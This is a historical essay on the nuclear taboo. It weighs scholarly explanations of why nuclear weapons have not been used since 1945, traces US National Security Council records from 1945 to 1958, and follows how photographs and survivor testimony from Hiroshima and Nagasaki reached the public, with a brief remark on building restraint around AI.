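# The nuclear taboo: how survivor testimony and images of harm build restraint, and what can replace them for AI

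## What the nuclear taboo is and how it might have formed

The nuclear taboo is the widely shared belief that no state may be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and on Nagasaki on August 9, and nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. Many scholars of international relations think the taboo is one reason why. Others doubt that the belief has done much to prevent nuclear use, or that it should be called a taboo.

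Estimates of the number killed by the two bombs depend on how many later deaths they include. According to the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement* (2024) of that year's Peace Prize, the bombs killed about 120,000 people, and a comparable number died of burns and radiation injuries in the months and years that followed. The Christian Science Monitor gives 140,000 dead in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki, which presumably includes many of the later deaths. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nihon Hidankyo* estimates that about 650,000 people survived. Survivors are known in Japanese as hibakusha, a word many writers now also use for people harmed by nuclear tests. About 114,000 survivors of the two bombings were still alive in 2024, most of them in their eighties, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Nobel Peace Prize Goes to Japanese Atomic Bomb Survivors*.

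The Nobel Committee credits the hibakusha with helping to create the taboo. Whether the Committee is right depends partly on what a taboo is and whether this one has prevented the use of nuclear weapons.

### The belief and the behaviour

A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct for a given kind of actor, such as doctors or states. A taboo is an especially forceful norm. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whose work is the starting point for most of this debate, borrows the idea from anthropology. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) explains that taboos protect people from behaviour they regard as dangerous. They usually forbid doing, saying or touching something, and people expect awful consequences if anyone breaks them. Stigma is a mark of disgrace on the weapon itself that discredits anyone who uses it.

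Tannenwald distinguishes the non-use of nuclear weapons from the taboo, which is "the normative belief about the behavior". Non-use can occur without a taboo, since a government with a handful of bombs and no aircraft ready to carry them will leave them unused whatever its leaders believe. And a nuclear strike in some future war would not prove that the taboo had never existed, just as a murder does not prove that there is no rule against murder.

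Eighty-one years without nuclear war cannot by themselves establish that the taboo exists. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) looks for evidence in how people talk about nuclear weapons (opinion polls, diplomatic statements, officials' private misgivings), in treaties that restrict their use, and in military policies that give them a smaller role. People don't always act on what they say, but Tannenwald argues that a belief can change conduct simply because people hold it. Leaders who see using the bomb as taboo will make different choices from leaders who see the bomb as just another weapon.

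The nuclear taboo separates nuclear weapons from all others, regardless of how many people they kill. Hitting a warship in mid-ocean with a small nuclear warhead would break it, but the American fire raid on Tokyo of 10 March 1945 would not, even though the raid killed 80,000 to 100,000 people by the figures Tannenwald cites, compared with 70,000 to 80,000 immediate deaths in Hiroshima. Tannenwald calls the taboo a "bright line" norm: once anyone crosses the threshold, everyone is immediately in a new world with unimaginable consequences. Tannenwald also suggests that by focusing attention on nuclear weapons, the taboo may keep people from feeling the same disgust at other weapons. In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional bombs equivalent in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

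The taboo also permits a good deal. Tannenwald contrasts it with the Hindu taboo on eating beef, because a state may own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States keep theirs until everyone disarms. Tannenwald also confines the taboo to first use, so it does not cover retaliation. The law on use is incomplete too. In 1996 the World Court advised that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "generally" unlawful, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about a state whose survival was at stake. A 2017 treaty bans use, but only for the countries that have joined it, and no nuclear-armed state has.

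This outcome was not inevitable. In 1945 the bomb carried no particular stigma, and about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use against Japan. Tannenwald describes two precedents from the Second World War that could shape how people thought about the bomb. One was the bombing of cities, and atomic bombing could easily be seen as more of the same. The other was poison gas, which had been used in the First World War but which armies largely avoided in the Second. In the Franck report of June 1945, a group of atomic scientists hoped that public disapproval would lead countries to avoid using the bomb, as they had largely avoided gas. Many soldiers expected the opposite. As late as 1958 Lieutenant General James Gavin, a leading American advocate of battlefield nuclear weapons, wrote that they would "become conventional" because they were cheap, effective and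 easy to handle.

### Four explanations of non-use

Tannenwald argues that the taboo is a necessary part of any explanation of nuclear non-use, but not that it is the only part or that it explains most of the record. In her account, norms make some actions more likely and others less. A leader who has absorbed the taboo may never seriously consider a nuclear strike, and one who has not still has to defend the idea to allies, voters and the United Nations, who may treat it as something a civilised state does not do.

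The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that states hold back because they fear retaliation. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of this school, argued that governments worry about winning or losing with conventional weapons but about annihilation with nuclear ones, so even reckless rulers become cautious. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, an essay against abolishing nuclear weapons, he called them "the only weapons ever invented that work decisively against their own use". This account explains restraint without moral revulsion. Any government that can weigh the consequences will behave the same way, and Waltz claimed that every new nuclear state had done so.

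Waltz went further and claimed that states with nuclear weapons have never fought one another. In *Sagan Responds*, the political scientist Scott Sagan replied that India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999, in which more than a thousand soldiers died. Sagan was right, but the war does little to weaken deterrence as an explanation of non-use, because neither side used a nuclear weapon.

Waltz has more trouble explaining wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald points out that the United States used no nuclear weapons in the about ten years after 1945 when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. It held back again in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. It is also puzzling that China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq all attacked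 the forces of nuclear powers, apparently without much fear of a nuclear reply.

These cases show that fear of a nuclear counter-strike cannot fully explain why leaders held back, but their other reasons need not have been moral. There may have been too few bombs or no good targets, the generals may not have been ready, or leaders may have feared consequences years later. Showing that morality played a part requires separate evidence, and Tannenwald concedes that the causes of things that did not happen are "notoriously difficult to pin down".

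T. V. Paul, another political scientist, explains the restraint through reputation. *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes non-use as a tradition, an "accustomed obligation" that nuclear states have kept up since 1945. Leaders understood how horrendous the effects would be, especially after the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s. They also saw that using the bomb on a country without one would make them look monstrous, signal the wrong intentions and set a precedent that others might follow. So they deterred themselves, and each decision to refrain made the next one easier, until the practice became an informal norm.

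Paul does not call this a taboo because people do not reason about real taboos. Most nuclear states announce when they might use their weapons, whereas nobody draws up a policy on when cannibalism would be acceptable. Communities also punish those who break a strong social taboo, sometimes with death, but a state that used nuclear weapons would face no such certain penalty. Paul adds that the norms against chemical and biological weapons have much firmer legal backing than the nuclear one, yet states have violated them more often.

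Tannenwald and Paul both think that norms and self-interest matter, but they disagree about how the two are related. Paul thinks moral considerations count to the extent that they affect reputation, and that the tradition is partly an invention that helped the great powers justify their monopoly. Tannenwald thinks the taboo has a moral core (it is wrong to kill the innocent) and that it grew despite stubborn American resistance because activists and weaker states pushed for it. On Paul's account, a leader who could use a nuclear weapon without damaging the country's reputation might be tempted to do so, while a leader who had absorbed the taboo Tannenwald describes would not be.

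Luck is another explanation for the absence of nuclear war since 1945. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, disputes that the period was a triumph of deterrence, because it contained "a series of disturbing close calls". The report covers 13 of them, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. In several, a technical fault or a breakdown in communication raised a false alarm and nearly triggered a large-scale launch. Individuals prevented it by gambling that the alarm was a glitch or refusing to take responsibility for firing.

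Luck mostly helps explain why a false alarm hasn't started a nuclear war that nobody wanted, while fear, reputation and moral belief give leaders reasons not to order a strike. But an officer may refuse to fire because firing seems unthinkable, in which case the norm contributed to what looks like luck. Tannenwald accepts that sheer luck has "no doubt" played some part.

### Where testimony would come in

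These explanations differ in how much survivors could have mattered. If Waltz is right, leaders need to know only that a nuclear war would destroy their country, and they could learn that as well from weapons tests as from any witness. Survivors could have mattered more in Paul's account. He argues that scientists, peace movements and leaders of developing countries made using the bomb more damaging to a country's reputation, and vivid evidence of what it does to people would have helped them. Survivors could have mattered most in Tannenwald's account, because a moral belief needs a source and they could have been one. Yet when she listed its sources in a 2010 interview, SGI Quarterly's *The Nuclear Taboo*, she named the global antinuclear movement, politics at the United Nations, the risk of escalation and the consciences of individual leaders. She did not list survivors separately. If they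 mattered, it was probably through their influence on the movement or on those leaders' consciences.

The Nobel Committee gives survivors a much larger part in forming the taboo. On 11 October 2024 it awarded the Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese confederation of bomb survivors, for its campaign to abolish nuclear weapons and for showing "through witness testimony" why nobody should use them again. The organisation received the prize in Oslo on 10 December (Norwegian Royal Court, *The Nobel Peace Prize 2024*, 2024). The committee said that a global movement arose in response to the bombings and spread knowledge of what the weapons do to people, and that a norm stigmatising the weapons' use gradually formed. It said Nihon Hidankyo and other hibakusha "contributed greatly to the establishment of the nuclear taboo".

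The committee made its claim in a prize citation, not a research paper, and did not weigh it against deterrence or luck. The taboo also seems to be older than Nihon Hidankyo. Paul quotes John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complaining in October 1953 that the United States had to find some way to "remove the taboo" from using nuclear weapons. Dulles wanted the taboo gone, which makes him a better witness to it than its admirers are. Nihon Hidankyo was founded in 1956, so it may have strengthened a taboo that was already forming, but it cannot have started one. Individual survivors could have done so earlier, but the committee itself says their fates "were long concealed and neglected".

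Sayuri Romei of the German Marshall Fund, who welcomed the prize, warned in an interview for *Hibakusha group receives Nobel Peace Prize* (Diaz-Maurin and Gaulkin, 2024) that once nobody can tell these stories first-hand, people will forget the human costs and the taboo will weaken. Her prediction follows from the committee's view that testimony sustains the taboo. If fear of retaliation sustains it instead, the deaths of the last survivors should change very little.

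For testimony to have had the effect the committee describes, five things had to happen in order:

1. Harm occurs, and people can tell which weapon caused it.
2. Somebody records it: survivors, doctors, photographers, reporters.
3. The public sees the record and takes it in.
4. Leaders feel the pressure, whether from voters, from allies or from their own consciences.
5. They hold back when they would otherwise have gone ahead.

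Any step in this chain can fail. Censors can suppress the record, and a public that sees it may decide that the victims deserved what they got. Leaders can also skip a step by seeing the reports and photographs before voters do. Americans' approval of the bombings in 1945 fits the chain, because the harm had occurred but few people had yet seen what it looked like. Relief at the end of a long war against a hated enemy would explain the approval just as well. The last step is the hardest to demonstrate, because it requires evidence that a leader had a real use for the bomb and decided against using it for this reason rather than another.

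Restraint is harder to build for artificial intelligence because the catastrophes that people fear from it, such as humans losing control of very capable systems, have not happened. Anyone who wants restraint in advance has to build it without photographs of victims or testimony from survivors. If the worst of those catastrophes killed everyone, there would be no witnesses afterwards either.

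## What leaders' records show about why the bomb was not used again

Only evidence from inside governments can show that a leader had a use for the bomb and gave it up for a particular reason. Political scientists look for this evidence by process tracing, which means following a decision through the minutes, diaries and memos written at the time and noting which considerations came up, who raised them and whether they affected the outcome. Each explanation of non-use predicts different evidence. If fear of retaliation stopped a strike, officials should have talked about Soviet bombers. If Korea or Vietnam offered no good targets, the objections should have come from the generals. If there was a taboo, officials should have felt unable to take an option they would otherwise have liked, and some should have resented the constraint.

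Tannenwald uses this method in a book that expands her 1999 article. The book covers Hiroshima, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, among other periods. She compares the taboo with five rival explanations: deterrence, fear of setting a precedent, the bomb's lack of military usefulness, shortages of weapons or of ways to deliver them, and the declining appeal of major war. The political scientist Carol Atkinson, reviewing the book, regretted that it barely mentions the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when deterrence presumably mattered a great deal.

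Process tracing can't easily detect a taboo that everyone in a government has fully absorbed, because nobody would propose a nuclear strike and there would be no debate to record. The most useful records therefore come from roughly 1945 to 1958, when people still argued about using the bomb.

### Four pathways

In her 2005 article, Tannenwald describes four ways the taboo developed. One is pressure from society, in which campaigners and international organisations publicise what a weapon does and make it harder for leaders to defend. Another, which she calls normative power politics, is a state's attempt to disgrace the weapons its rival depends on. The Soviet Union had the larger army and the United States relied more on the bomb, so Moscow kept proposing a ban on nuclear use while it built its own nuclear weapons. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a "ban the bomb" petition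 in Stockholm, which 500 million people signed. China's leaders promoted it, hoping to discourage an American nuclear strike in Korea.

In the third pathway, individual leaders may hold back because they think using the bomb is wrong or have decided it has no military value. The fourth pathway is repetition, which is also central to Paul's account of a tradition. The habit of restraint can start for any reason, even a shortage of bombs.

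Besides influencing campaigners and leaders, survivors could give a rival state something to publicise. Repetition can do its work without any testimony at all.

### Truman after Nagasaki

President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* quotes the strike order of 25 July 1945, which set no limit on the number of atomic bombs. Crews were to drop more bombs on Japan as soon as the bombs were ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, told the army chief of staff, George Marshall, that the next one was ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon President Harry Truman told his cabinet he had ordered the atomic bombing stopped. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his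 diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

This is the plainest record from these years of a leader holding back because of what the bomb does to people. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, thinks that Truman had misunderstood the plan. In his journal on 25 July, Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told the secretary of war to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". Most scholars doubt that he meant it, but Wellerstein takes him at his word. If Wellerstein is right, Truman learned within days that the bombs had killed whole populations, and then he changed the order. He was the one person who could act on that knowledge, and it did not reach him through the newspapers or the voters.

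It is less clear what Truman had seen. Tannenwald writes that he acted after receiving reports and photographs of the bomb's effects, but the diary entry that Wellerstein quotes does not mention photographs. Any pictures that had reached Washington by 10 August were almost certainly taken from aircraft, so they would have shown flattened streets rather than burned people. Truman probably thought of the children because of the reports, or because he could infer that bombing a city would kill them.

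Truman's conscience made him reluctant to use a third bomb, but four days after his order he was ready to use one. On 14 August, with Japan's surrender still unconfirmed, he met the British diplomat John Balfour. According to Balfour's telegram, which appears in Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), the president remarked "sadly" that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. The surrender came before he could do so.

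Truman's reluctance did shape his peacetime decisions. In notes for a speech that December, he described the bomb as a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". He later told officials that it was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept the sole authority to use them. Tannenwald thinks that arrangements like this marked the bomb as a special kind of weapon and helped the taboo form. She adds that the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Dwight Eisenhower had been president first.

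Groves wanted the public to see the bomb as an ordinary weapon. As reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, he and the War Department tried to play down the evidence. Tannenwald thinks they worried that people would compare the bomb with poison gas, which President Franklin Roosevelt had called "terrible and inhumane" in 1943. In 1946 Harvey Bundy, a former War Department aide, wrote that the plan had been to explode the bomb high in the air to limit radioactive poisoning, so that nobody could accuse the United States of using gas. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks this is probably untrue, since officials gave little thought to radioactivity before Hiroshima and chose the height mainly for its blast effect. But if Bundy invented this excuse afterwards, it is good evidence of what officials were worried about by then. They evidently expected news of radiation sickness to stigmatise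 the bomb, though this does not show that it would have.

### Korea, 1953

When Eisenhower became president in January 1953, he inherited a stalemated war in Korea against China and North Korea, neither of which had nuclear weapons. He had few of Truman's scruples about using atomic weapons, and he raised the idea himself in secret National Security Council meetings with his senior ministers and military advisers.

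Eisenhower considered using atomic weapons in Korea within a month of taking office. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council*, from 11 February, records a report by the American commander in the region that Communist troops and supplies filled the Kaesong area, about 28 square miles that had been off limits to attack since the armistice talks. Eisenhower thought it a good target for tactical atomic weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke of "the moral problem" and of the Soviet Union's success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, a "false distinction" that Dulles wanted to break down. Eisenhower said that if the allies objected to atomic weapons, Washington might ask them to send three or more divisions instead, but he decided not to discuss weapons with them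 for the time being.

On 31 March, Eisenhower again raised the idea of using atomic weapons in Korea. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* records that he admitted Korea offered few good tactical targets. He still thought using the weapons would be worthwhile if they brought a substantial victory and moved the front to the narrow "waist" of the peninsula. Deane Malott, a civilian consultant at the meeting, wanted to use a couple of them. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on the allies would be very serious, because the allies expected a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to be fought on their territory. He and Dulles agreed completely that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons. Dulles conceded that world opinion at the time ruled out using one.

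By May the generals were more willing to use atomic weapons, at least in their plans. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* summarises a military briefing on six plans for Korea. The briefers said that any plan to extend the war beyond Korea would require atomic weapons in considerable numbers. They were less sure about using them against the Chinese troops dug into Korean hillsides. Eisenhower was not satisfied with that, because he thought atomic weapons might be cheaper, "dollar-wise", than shipping ordinary ammunition across the Pacific to shell the dugouts.

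Walter Bedell Smith, standing in for Dulles, then described the political risks of a wider war. The allies might withdraw their troops from the United Nations force, NATO would probably break up temporarily, the Soviet Union would probably intervene, and a general war was a real possibility. Smith also thought that most of the allies would forgive the wider war and renew their support if it brought a quick victory. Eisenhower was more worried. He said many Europeans believed that nothing could be worse than a global war, because it would obliterate European civilisation.

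An armistice ended the fighting in July, so nobody knows what Eisenhower would have done if the talks had failed. The records show that he had a target at Kaesong and no personal objection to hitting it. The objection he kept raising was how the allies would react.

### A taboo before the fallout scare

T. V. Paul quotes Dulles's remark about removing the taboo, made on 7 October 1953, six months after the March meeting. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Dulles was repeating an "often-expressed view". Both meetings came before March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test set off worldwide protests.

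This is a problem for any account that begins with protest. Tannenwald herself dates the mass movement against nuclear weapons from 1954 and describes the public as largely quiet about the bomb until the early 1950s. The movement may have greatly strengthened the taboo, but Dulles was complaining about the taboo before the movement began. In February 1953 he blamed it on Soviet propaganda. Allied fears of becoming the battleground also came up that spring, and Truman and the United Nations had for years treated the bomb as different from other weapons. In 1948 a UN commission put it in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, along with lethal chemical and biological weapons. The people of Hiroshima had rallied for abolition in October 1949, defying the American occupation's rules, but nothing in these minutes suggests that Dulles was thinking of them.

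Tannenwald puts weight on the fact that leaders themselves used the word "taboo", but the word may have come from S. Everett Gleason, the official who drafted the minutes of both meetings. The minutes are summaries, not transcripts, and he wrote up the March discussion a week afterwards. The idea itself was not his, because in April 1953 the State Department wrote separately of a need to "reduce the moral stigma" on atomic weapons.

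### The campaign to make the bomb ordinary

The Eisenhower administration spent the next five years trying to get rid of that stigma. In October 1953 it adopted a policy under which, in a war, it would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". The State and Defense departments soon disagreed about what this meant, Bedell Smith told Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*. While the Council was drafting the policy, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had asked whether the government intended to use the weapons it was spending so much on. Eisenhower answered that he would use them in a general war, but that the military should not plan on them for "minor affairs". He said nothing would upset the whole world as much as announcing a decision to use them.

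In public, Dulles argued that a nuclear weapon was just a bigger bomb. At a press conference in December 1954, during a crisis with China over the offshore islands of Quemoy and Matsu, he said the United States would gradually come to use atomic weapons as conventional ones for tactical purposes, and he compared their use with the Allied bombing of German cities. That month NATO adopted plans to use tactical nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack. In 1957 Dulles wrote in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that newer weapons need not cause "vast destruction and widespread harm to humanity".

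In private, Dulles was less confident. On 27 May 1957 the Defense Department wanted more freedom to use nuclear weapons in local wars, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council* records why he resisted. He began by insisting that he accepted as fully as anyone in the room that nuclear weapons would inevitably become conventional, but he argued that world opinion was not ready. He cited the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who believed "as a result of deep religious feelings" that using such weapons was wrong. He also cited warnings from all the assistant secretaries of state of a disastrous effect on opinion in their regions. He said that using the weapons would make the world see the United States as a ruthless military power, as it had once seen Germany.

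Dulles mentioned Hiroshima too, but only as a measure of size. He said the American "little bang weapons" were of the type that had produced "such sensational results" there, so he doubted that anyone could fight a limited war with them. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, interrupted to say that designers were working on weapons a tenth or even a twentieth the size of the Nagasaki bomb. Dulles had not known this, and he replied that the allies did not know it either.

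He did not get everything he wanted. The Council softened the passage on local wars but adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as conventional "from a military point of view". So world opinion made leaders hesitate to use the bomb, while the armed forces built their war plans around it.

In August 1958, Eisenhower said that even the new thermonuclear weapons were not "as powerful as is world opinion today" in dictating American policy, a remark historians often quote. Tannenwald treats this as an admission that the campaign had failed. But Eisenhower was talking to advisers who were enthusiastic about recent weapons tests, and much of that year's worry about opinion concerned testing. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles argues that unless the United States took a radical step, it would look like "a militaristic nation in world opinion", without friends or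 allies. He said the Japanese government could not stand with Washington. This is about as close as the American records from these years come to the hibakusha, whom Dulles did not mention. Eisenhower's remark therefore explains the halt in testing later that year better than it explains restraint in war.

In the 1960s, more leaders had moral objections of their own. Tannenwald reports that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, found using nuclear weapons largely unthinkable, for moral as well as military and political reasons. Rusk later wrote that if the United States had used them, it would have worn "the mark of Cain for generations to come". Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger talked about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. Tannenwald interprets this talk as a bluff, because they knew that other people's beliefs constrained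 them even if they did not share those beliefs.

### Other readings of the same papers

In the minutes from 1953 to 1957, leaders repeatedly cite the opinion of allies and of the wider world, but nobody describes a photograph or quotes a survivor. Survivors may still have had influence, since a leader can cite world opinion without saying what shaped it. But if their testimony reached the White House at all, it did so as a general sense that other people would be appalled.

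Deterrence may explain much of this opinion, since the allies feared Soviet bombs and did not want to be the battleground. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Winston Churchill, then Britain's prime minister, warned Eisenhower in Bermuda in December 1953 of "a world-wide revulsion" if the United States used atomic weapons first. He also said that the British people feared Soviet retaliation against their cities. Revulsion and fear of retaliation both gave America's allies reason to oppose using the weapons, and the minutes do not show how much each mattered. But fear of retaliation does not explain why Dulles spoke of a moral problem, or why he campaigned to change what people thought of the weapons. Tannenwald adds that the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers came only in the 1960s, after a tentative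 taboo had appeared.

A shortage of bombs explains less of the restraint, at least under Eisenhower. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 1957 that for many years the stockpile would not be large enough for "any promiscuous use". But a few weapons would have been enough to strike Kaesong, and Eisenhower twice dismissed the complaint that Korea had few good targets. The shortage probably mattered more under Truman, who had far fewer bombs.

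Leaders may also have cited opinion as a pretext. The meetings were secret, so ministers were not performing for voters, but they were trying to win arguments with one another, and a secretary of state could use the allies' feelings against the Pentagon. Some of the opinion that leaders cited was clearly softer in private than in public. In 1957 Dulles presented Adenauer as a man with religious objections. Yet at the October 1953 meeting General Matthew Ridgway reported that Adenauer and Churchill had both told him, in great confidence, that they would let the United States launch nuclear weapons from bases in their countries if war came. Adenauer may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted in a world war what he thought wrong in a small one. Churchill, in his last talk with Eisenhower at Bermuda, seemed to mind an announcement more than the use itself.

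Still, Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to be free to use the bomb, so they had no reason to invent the constraint they repeatedly admitted they faced.

Scott Sagan thinks that prudence explains non-use better than moral belief and, like Paul, prefers to call it a tradition. Tannenwald replies that the leaders themselves spoke of a taboo that carried a sense of obligation. But in the 1950s mostly other people felt that obligation, and she accepts that Eisenhower and Dulles did not personally share the taboo. A leader who gives way to a belief he does not hold is protecting his alliances and his country's reputation, so Paul's account of reputation describes the men in these meetings better than hers does. Her account may well describe the publics they were worried about, because using the bomb could damage a country's reputation only if those publics felt some revulsion at it.

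### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Tannenwald acknowledges that a full account would have to show how leaders elsewhere came to accept the taboo. Her evidence about them comes mostly from their declarations and actions, not from minutes of their meetings. She finds it hard to be certain what Soviet leaders believed. In the late 1960s they built up their conventional forces so that they would not have to start a nuclear exchange in a war with NATO, which suggests fear of devastation more than moral belief. Moscow promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993, when its army was much weaker.

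Some evidence suggests that moral concerns helped restrain Israel's leaders. The historian Avner Cohen argues that they were reluctant to consider nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973, partly for practical reasons and partly because of a "double sense of prohibition" that came from the growing international norm and Israel's own moral code.

India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and promised the next year not to use them first. Pakistan, which had a weaker army, refused to make the same promise. NATO had also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first when it faced a larger Soviet army. Policies on first use seem to follow the balance of conventional forces, as one would expect if governments based them on strategic calculation. But a declared policy does not show whether a leader would be willing to carry it out.

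## When the photographs and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reached the public

By March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles were complaining about a nuclear "tabu". *Life* magazine had first shown photographs of the bombs' victims to a mass American audience only six months earlier, so if those pictures helped to build the taboo, they did so very quickly. But Japanese and American readers had learned a good deal about the victims before 1952, mostly from written accounts.

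### The first weeks

Yoshito Matsushige was a photographer for Hiroshima's newspaper, the Chugoku Shimbun. On 6 August 1945 he wandered the city for ten hours with enough film for twenty-four exposures (Mitchell, 2019, *The Photographer and the Flash*). Five of his pictures survive, and no others clearly show the centre of Hiroshima that day. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Yosuke Yamahata took about a hundred photographs there in twelve hours (MDWiki, *Yōsuke Yamahata*). The Japanese military had sent him to gather material for propaganda. He later called it a blessing that the army never used his pictures to rally people for more fighting.

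At first the Japanese press told its readers very little about the bomb. *Roots of Nuclearism* (Hook, 1988) follows one leading daily, the Asahi Shimbun, through August and September 1945. The government played down the bomb until the surrender on 15 August. The Asahi reported on 7 August that incendiaries had "slightly damaged" Hiroshima, and it later passed on official advice to wear white and trust the air-raid shelters. Meanwhile, the government was protesting to Washington that the bomb was a new crime against humanity.

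For about a month after the surrender, Japanese newspapers were almost free of censorship. The Asahi printed its first pictures of the two cities on 19 and 25 August, and another daily, the Mainichi, ran photographs by Yamahata on 21 August. Reporters described burned people in Nagasaki whose faces nobody could recognise. On 29 August the surgeon Masao Tsuzuki gave a largely correct account of radiation sickness in the Asahi, explaining that radiation was killing people who had survived the explosion almost unhurt.

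British readers got the news on 5 September, when the Daily Express published a report by the Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett. He had reached Hiroshima two days earlier, slightly ahead of the official press party, and had visited the hospitals. Tanter (2005), in *Voice and Silence in the First Nuclear War*, quotes him as saying that his first reaction to the bomb had been relief that it had ended the war.

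Back in Tokyo, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell of the Manhattan Project told Burchett that he had fallen for Japanese propaganda. Farrell then visited Hiroshima himself, and the Asahi quoted him as saying that nobody should ever use something so horrible again. The New York Times left out that remark and reported his denial of lingering radioactivity. American suspicions had some basis, because at least one Japanese official proposed publicising the horrors of the bomb to offset accusations of Japanese war crimes. But Burchett was right about the patients, and in November General Groves told the Senate that radiation poisoning was "a very pleasant way to die".

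### Censorship and confiscated film

The American occupation authorities issued a press code on 19 September 1945 that banned anything that might disturb "public tranquility". The code did not mention the atomic bomb, but censors applied this ban to coverage of the bombings. The authorities had just suspended the Asahi newspaper for two days, partly over an interview in which the politician Ichiro Hatoyama called the use of the bomb a war crime.

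Hook reports the historian Satoru Ubuki's count of the Asahi's coverage of the bomb. The paper carried at least 115 items in the 43 days before the code, but only 99 in the following ten and a half months. Two-thirds of those 99 were dispatches from abroad, and criticism of the bombings disappeared. Hook concedes that editors might have lost interest anyway, but while that could explain the drop in articles, it hardly explains why all the critical ones disappeared.

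Enforcement was patchy. Censors faulted 94 articles in the Chugoku Shimbun, but only one of them dealt with the bombing, according to the newspaper's own investigation. Either the censors let a lot through or the editors had learned what to leave out. A sister paper took a bigger risk on 6 July 1946 by printing three photographs from the day of the bombing, including two that Matsushige had taken at Miyuki Bridge. The poet Kiyoko Horiba later found a memorandum in an American archive that judged the article a violation, partly because it was "disturbing". Officials summoned Matsushige, told him he should have asked first, and requested copies. He remembered the response as milder than he had expected.

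This episode, which the Chugoku Shimbun reported in 2023, contradicts the common claim that nobody printed his photographs until 1952. But a local evening paper reached few people, and the authorities were much stricter about other images. In 1946 they confiscated documentary footage shot by a 32-man Japanese crew, and the United States kept it until 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2017). The Asahi burned its film of the atomic bombings on occupation orders, but one of its photographers, Hajime Miyatake, hid his negatives under the floor of his house, and 119 of his pictures survive, according to an Asahi article reposted on PBase.

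Hook dates the end of censorship to October 1949, while the National Museum dates it to the end of the occupation in 1952. The earlier date fits books better. *The Bells of Nagasaki*, a memoir by the doctor and survivor Takashi Nagai, was published in 1949 after a two-year delay. The occupation authorities made the publisher add an account of Japanese atrocities in Manila so that readers would also learn about Japan's victims. Large collections of photographs took longer to appear.

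### Hersey and Stimson

Americans could read about the victims long before they saw photographs of them. In August 1946 *The New Yorker* published "Hiroshima", an article without photographs in which the journalist John Hersey followed six survivors through the bombing and its aftermath. The book version sold more than a million copies worldwide within six months.

Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war in 1945, defended the bombings in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. He argued that the bombs had ended the war without an invasion of Japan, which he had been told might cause more than a million casualties among American forces alone. Historians have disputed that number ever since.

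A large majority of Americans had already approved of the bombings in 1945, so Stimson had few people to convert. The National Museum credits defences like his with a marked effect on public perception, but at most he kept approval from slipping. Readers could also believe both Hersey, who described what the bomb did to six people, and Stimson, who claimed that using it had saved many more lives. They could be appalled by the burns and still think the decision was right.

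### The photographs of 1952

Japan regained its sovereignty in April 1952. On 6 August the magazine Asahi Graph published a special issue with pictures of victims, among them a soldier with burns all over his body. Masami Onuka, an army photographer, took three of the most graphic pictures, but the magazine did not credit him. The issue went through several printings and sold about 700,000 copies, according to Atomic Photographers' *Masami Onuka*. The University of Maryland's *Photography* dates the issue to 1951, but the other histories date it to 1952. Kyoto University students exhibited photographs and drawings of the damage in the summer of 1951, which may explain the earlier date.

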